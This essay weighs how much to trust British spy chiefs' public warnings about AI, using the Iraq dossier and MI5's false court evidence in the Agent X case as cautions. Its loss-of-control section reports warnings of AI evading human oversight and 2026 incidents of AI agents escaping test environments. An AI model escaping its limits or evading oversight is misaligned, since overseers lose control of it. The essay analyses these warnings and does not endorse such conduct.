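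Three inquiries looked at the dossier. In January 2004 Lord Hutton rejected the allegation that the government had probably known the 45-minute claim to be wrong when it published it. That July, Lord Butler found that the dossier's judgements went to, but not beyond, the outer limits of the available intelligence, and that its wording might have made readers think the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was. He also criticised the dossier for not saying what sort of weapons the 45-minute claim referred to. In 2016 Sir John Chilcot concluded that the government had presented its judgements about the threat with a certainty that was not justified.

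Some of the underlying assessments were mistaken, and the public version left out much of the doubt they contained. A chief could repeat either error when speaking about AI. If MI6's analysts are wrong about how soon AI will improve itself, an honest summary of their view will be wrong too. In Doha, Metreweli asked other countries to support her government's plan, but the published extracts of her speech left out the doubt that AISI had expressed.

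Outsiders can test many AI models and read AISI's results, whereas they could not inspect Iraq's weapons sites. The chiefs have also not used AI to argue for anything as drastic as an invasion. And Iraq may have made them more careful, since, according to Dylan and Maguire, British officials still remember the reckoning that followed. The dossier is a reason to look for missing caveats, especially when a chief is supporting a policy, but not a reason to assume that the danger is imaginary.

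### The Beth case

The second cautionary case is about MI5's account of its own behaviour. An MI5 informant known as Agent X, a violent neo-Nazi, abused a woman whom the courts call Beth and tried to frighten her by telling her that he worked for MI5. In June 2020 the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone was investigating X. MI5's head of communications confirmed to him in a series of conversations that X was an agent, although MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny whether someone is an agent.

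In January 2022 the government went to court to stop the BBC from identifying X. Witness A, a deputy director with 18 years at MI5, said in evidence that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied X's role. MI5 later relied on the same account against Beth, first in her claim at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal and then in the High Court. The account was false, and this emerged only because De Simone produced notes and recordings, according to the judgment by Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain (2025) in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*.

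MI5's explanation then changed in stages. An internal inquiry and an outside lawyer concluded that people had made mistakes but hadn't deliberately misled anyone. In July 2025, Carr and colleagues found serious procedural flaws in those investigations and declined to rely on them. On 17 March 2026, McCallum announced in *Director General MI5 Statement* (2026) that MI5 had settled Beth's claim "without admission of liability". He apologised for "MI5 mistakes in this litigation" and said MI5 had "relied on incorrect evidence" and kept poor records.

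Four months later, Sir John Goldring, who had investigated for the surveillance inspectorate, concluded that MI5 had given three courts "false evidence, based on lies" (IBTimes UK, *Why Is MI5 Being Accused of Lying to the Courts?*). He found that the officer who had spoken to De Simone repeatedly lied about it afterwards. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) listed "serious and systemic failures", including by others in MI5 who knew what had happened but let the false account stand.

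MI5 told the High Court in September that it accepted the findings "without reservation", that one officer had resigned and that it had suspended another, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's domestic spy agency admits giving courts evidence based on 'lies'*. In November the court decided that contempt proceedings would not be in the public interest, but left the police free to pass any evidence of a crime to prosecutors. McCallum apologised again, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026).

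McCallum's March statement was apologetic, and it was true that MI5 had made mistakes and kept poor records. But the statement left out the most serious part, so anyone who relied on it alone would have thought the problem was carelessness. Goldring was still at work at the time, so McCallum could hardly have announced what Goldring would find.

The case matters most for what MI5 says about its own use of AI. In October 2025 McCallum said his teams used AI "ethically and responsibly", and Beth's experience is a good reason for an inspector to check that. The case matters less for claims about hostile states or AI models, because the published findings are about officers who hid a conversation and don't suggest that MI5 invented a threat. Still, the false account remained in sworn evidence. Irwin Mitchell's *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026) explains that a person who lies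 to a court can go to prison for up to two years, a penalty that doesn't apply to a chief who exaggerates in a speech.

The case also shows how an overseer can repeat a service's mistake. IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office* says its inspectors first concluded, correctly, that MI5 had departed from its policy. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* revealed that they changed their report after MI5 gave them false information.

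Judges give special respect to security assessments because the staff have expertise and many sources of information. Carr and colleagues wrote that this respect is warranted only if the courts can have "confidence without reservation in the processes" that produce the assessments. Someone listening to a speech knows almost nothing about those processes and can't examine secret evidence in a closed hearing, so they have less reason to defer than a judge does.

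### Seven tests for a claim

Readers can judge a speech one sentence at a time, asking seven questions about each, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole speech.

| Test | What makes the claim better evidence of belief | Why the test is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wording | The chief deliberately adds or drops a hedge from one year to the next | A new speechwriter may just prefer different words |
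| Place and length | The subject comes early and gets a long passage | Recent news can push a subject up or down |
| Precision | The chief names an actor, a date or a probability | Secrecy strips detail from true claims too |
| Cost of what follows | The service moves staff or money away from other work | Ministers may be paying, for reasons of their own |
| Agreement with formal documents | Analysts, a parliamentary committee or a national strategy reach the same judgement | They may all depend on what the service told them |
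| Independent corroboration | Scientists, courts or journalists find the same thing by other means | It may come years later |
| Omissions | The chief mentions evidence that weakens the claim | Outsiders don't know what else the chief could have said |

Corroboration is the most useful test of whether a claim is true, but a service can sincerely believe something false. The number of staff a service assigns to a problem is a better guide to what it believes, because MI5, for example, has few officers to spare and is unlikely to move many of them to a problem it doesn't take seriously. Among formal documents, an assessment that analysts wrote under common rules is stronger evidence than a national strategy, which ministers approve and which may contain the policy the chief is promoting. The place and length of a remark are the weakest evidence.

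### The tests on deepfakes

McCallum's remark in October 2023 that deepfakes could cause "all kinds of confusion and dissension and chaos in our societies" does badly on most of the tests. His wording didn't become firmer over time. The word "deepfake" doesn't appear in his 2025 threat update, where he spoke instead of states that exploit AI to manipulate elections. He made the remark on a visit that was mainly about Chinese theft of technology, possibly in reply to a question. He gave no actor, date or probability, and "all kinds of" could cover almost anything.

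Little new action followed McCallum's remarks. The government's taskforce on defending democracy already existed, and the gaps in the law on edited campaign material remained. The NCSC's formal forecasts the next month were milder. A parliamentary committee later called for preparations against foreign interference, but it agreed with McCallum only on the need for caution, not on the scale of the effect.

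The evidence from the 2024 general election didn't support McCallum's talk of chaos. He also didn't explain how a fake would lead to disorder in the streets, although the fake recording of Sadiq Khan soon showed one way this might happen. The remark is good evidence that MI5 was watching the technology, but it hardly shows that its analysts thought chaos was likely.

### The tests on cyber attacks

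In his October 2025 speech, McCallum said that states exploit AI to "sharpen their cyber attacks". The remark took up half a sentence, and he named no state or incident. It was no more prominently placed, no longer and no more precise than the remark about deepfakes.

McCallum's statement agrees much better with formal documents. The NCSC had already forecast much the same, with dates and terms from the probability yardstick, so he was less specific than GCHQ's analysts had been in public. A year later he spoke more strongly, saying that AI was "already supercharging" the contest, but he included defenders as well as attackers, which makes the remark look less like a simple attempt to cause alarm.

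The government then committed tens of millions of pounds to AI-based cyber defence, though this spending is stronger evidence of what ministers believed than of what MI5 believed. Independent evidence of what AI can do is good, since models have found serious flaws in widely used software. Evidence of how often states use it in attacks is poor, because the NCSC's incident totals don't record AI's role. McCallum did not say how much difference AI made. Even so, it is reasonable to conclude that the services believed what he said. The belief probably came from GCHQ's analysis rather than separate work by MI5, so it should not be counted as a second opinion.

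### The tests on loss of control

McCallum's 2025 warning about "potential future risks" from autonomous AI that "may evade human oversight and control" is the hardest of the three to interpret. In 2026 he dropped "future" and spoke of the alignment problem, and Metreweli then used "imminent" for recursive self-improvement. The chiefs had at least become more willing to discuss the subject, but these phrases refer to different things, so the wording can't be used to measure rising concern.

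The warning came near the end of the 2025 speech. He spent about 150 words on autonomous AI and about 230 on MI5's difficulties in the courts. On its MI5's *News and Speeches* page, MI5 filed the speech under terrorism, state threats, Northern Ireland, partnerships and accountability. Northern Ireland got a label after a passage of a few sentences, while AI got none. That may only mean that MI5 had no suitable label, but it fits the impression that AI was a minor subject that year. (McCallum did introduce it as a risk he couldn't ignore, so its late position may also have been for emphasis.)

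The sentence is deliberately imprecise, and its hedges leave room for almost any probability. It also committed MI5 to little, since all that MI5's head described in 2025 was "thinking deeply". The AI Threat Assessment Centre, which he announced the following year, is the best sign that MI5 had come to take AI threats more seriously. But the centre also works on misuse, and without published budget or staff figures, outsiders can't tell how much of its work concerns loss of control.

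The formal documents mostly agree with him. Britain had signed a declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit that mentioned unintended problems of control, and AISI's report two months after the speech was starker than anything he said. AISI's tests and the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents got out of their test environments, support the idea that AI can go beyond the limits people set, but they don't show that it can escape for long. He didn't mention the less dramatic danger that people will stop supervising AI properly, and he gave no estimate of likelihood.

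Together, these points suggest that in 2025 MI5 thought the risk deserved some attention and that ignoring it would be hard to defend later. They don't show that MI5 thought a loss of control was likely, or even that it had a settled view.

### Three opinions or one

The services may also have said similar things because they were all repeating somebody else. They might be following a government line, since all three answer to ministers and their recent chiefs have often worked together. Or they might be repeating what AI companies say about their own products, because a spy agency has few other ways to learn what an unreleased model can do. Companies can gain from sounding alarmed, because a model that worries spies also seems powerful to investors.

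Three warnings deserve more weight if the chiefs made them independently than if all three read from the same government brief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief would give a public warning 80% of the time if the service's analysts had found good evidence of a serious danger, and 40% of the time if they hadn't. Someone who starts at even odds should think there is a 67% chance of good evidence after one warning. Three independent warnings would raise that to 89%. With a shared brief, it would stay at 67%, because the second and third warnings would add no new evidence.

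The timing of a speech can help show what a service believes, because a service that warns before ministers do is less likely to be following them. Metreweli spoke five days after AISI's letter and Burnham's speech, so her timing is little evidence of an independent view. McCallum's 2025 warning came before AISI's starkest public warning but two years after the summit declaration, so its timing is ambiguous.

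Shared mistakes are better evidence of borrowing than shared conclusions, because two people can reach the same correct conclusion independently but are unlikely to make the same strange error. If a chief repeated a figure that a company later withdrew, or used a company's unusual definition of a common term, it would suggest that the chief had borrowed from the company. "Imminent" is a possible case, because Anthropic had recently used a similar word in its share-offering documents, but it is also an ordinary English word, so this is weak evidence.

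Disagreement is the best sign that a chief is speaking independently, especially when it is awkward for the chief. In October 2026, McCallum played down Russia's online trolls two days after Burnham had accused Russia of interfering in the 2016 referendum. He didn't contradict Burnham, but he clearly wasn't just repeating the government's position. Nobody has yet reported a chief doing something similar on loss of control, such as saying that a minister's timetable is too short, or that a company's model is more dangerous, or less capable, than the company claims.

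It also matters whether a service has evidence of its own. MI5 investigates terrorists, so when McCallum says that it has caught some trying to use AI, he is drawing on its own investigations. GCHQ sees cyber attacks that companies may miss. Neither service has an obvious secret source on whether a model will obey its instructions, unless it tests models itself or steals the results of foreign laboratories. For now it seems safest to treat the chiefs' statements on misuse as partly independent evidence, and their statements on loss of control as mostly reflecting the views of people they have listened to.

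Dated documents could settle whether Metreweli's warning was a separate judgement. It would count as one if MI6 had written a classified assessment of recursive self-improvement months before Burnham spoke, using information that neither AISI nor the companies had. The Intelligence and Security Committee could ask to see such papers and, without revealing a source, publish a short statement on whether the speech matched them. After the Beth case, it should ask for the original papers rather than the service's summary of them.
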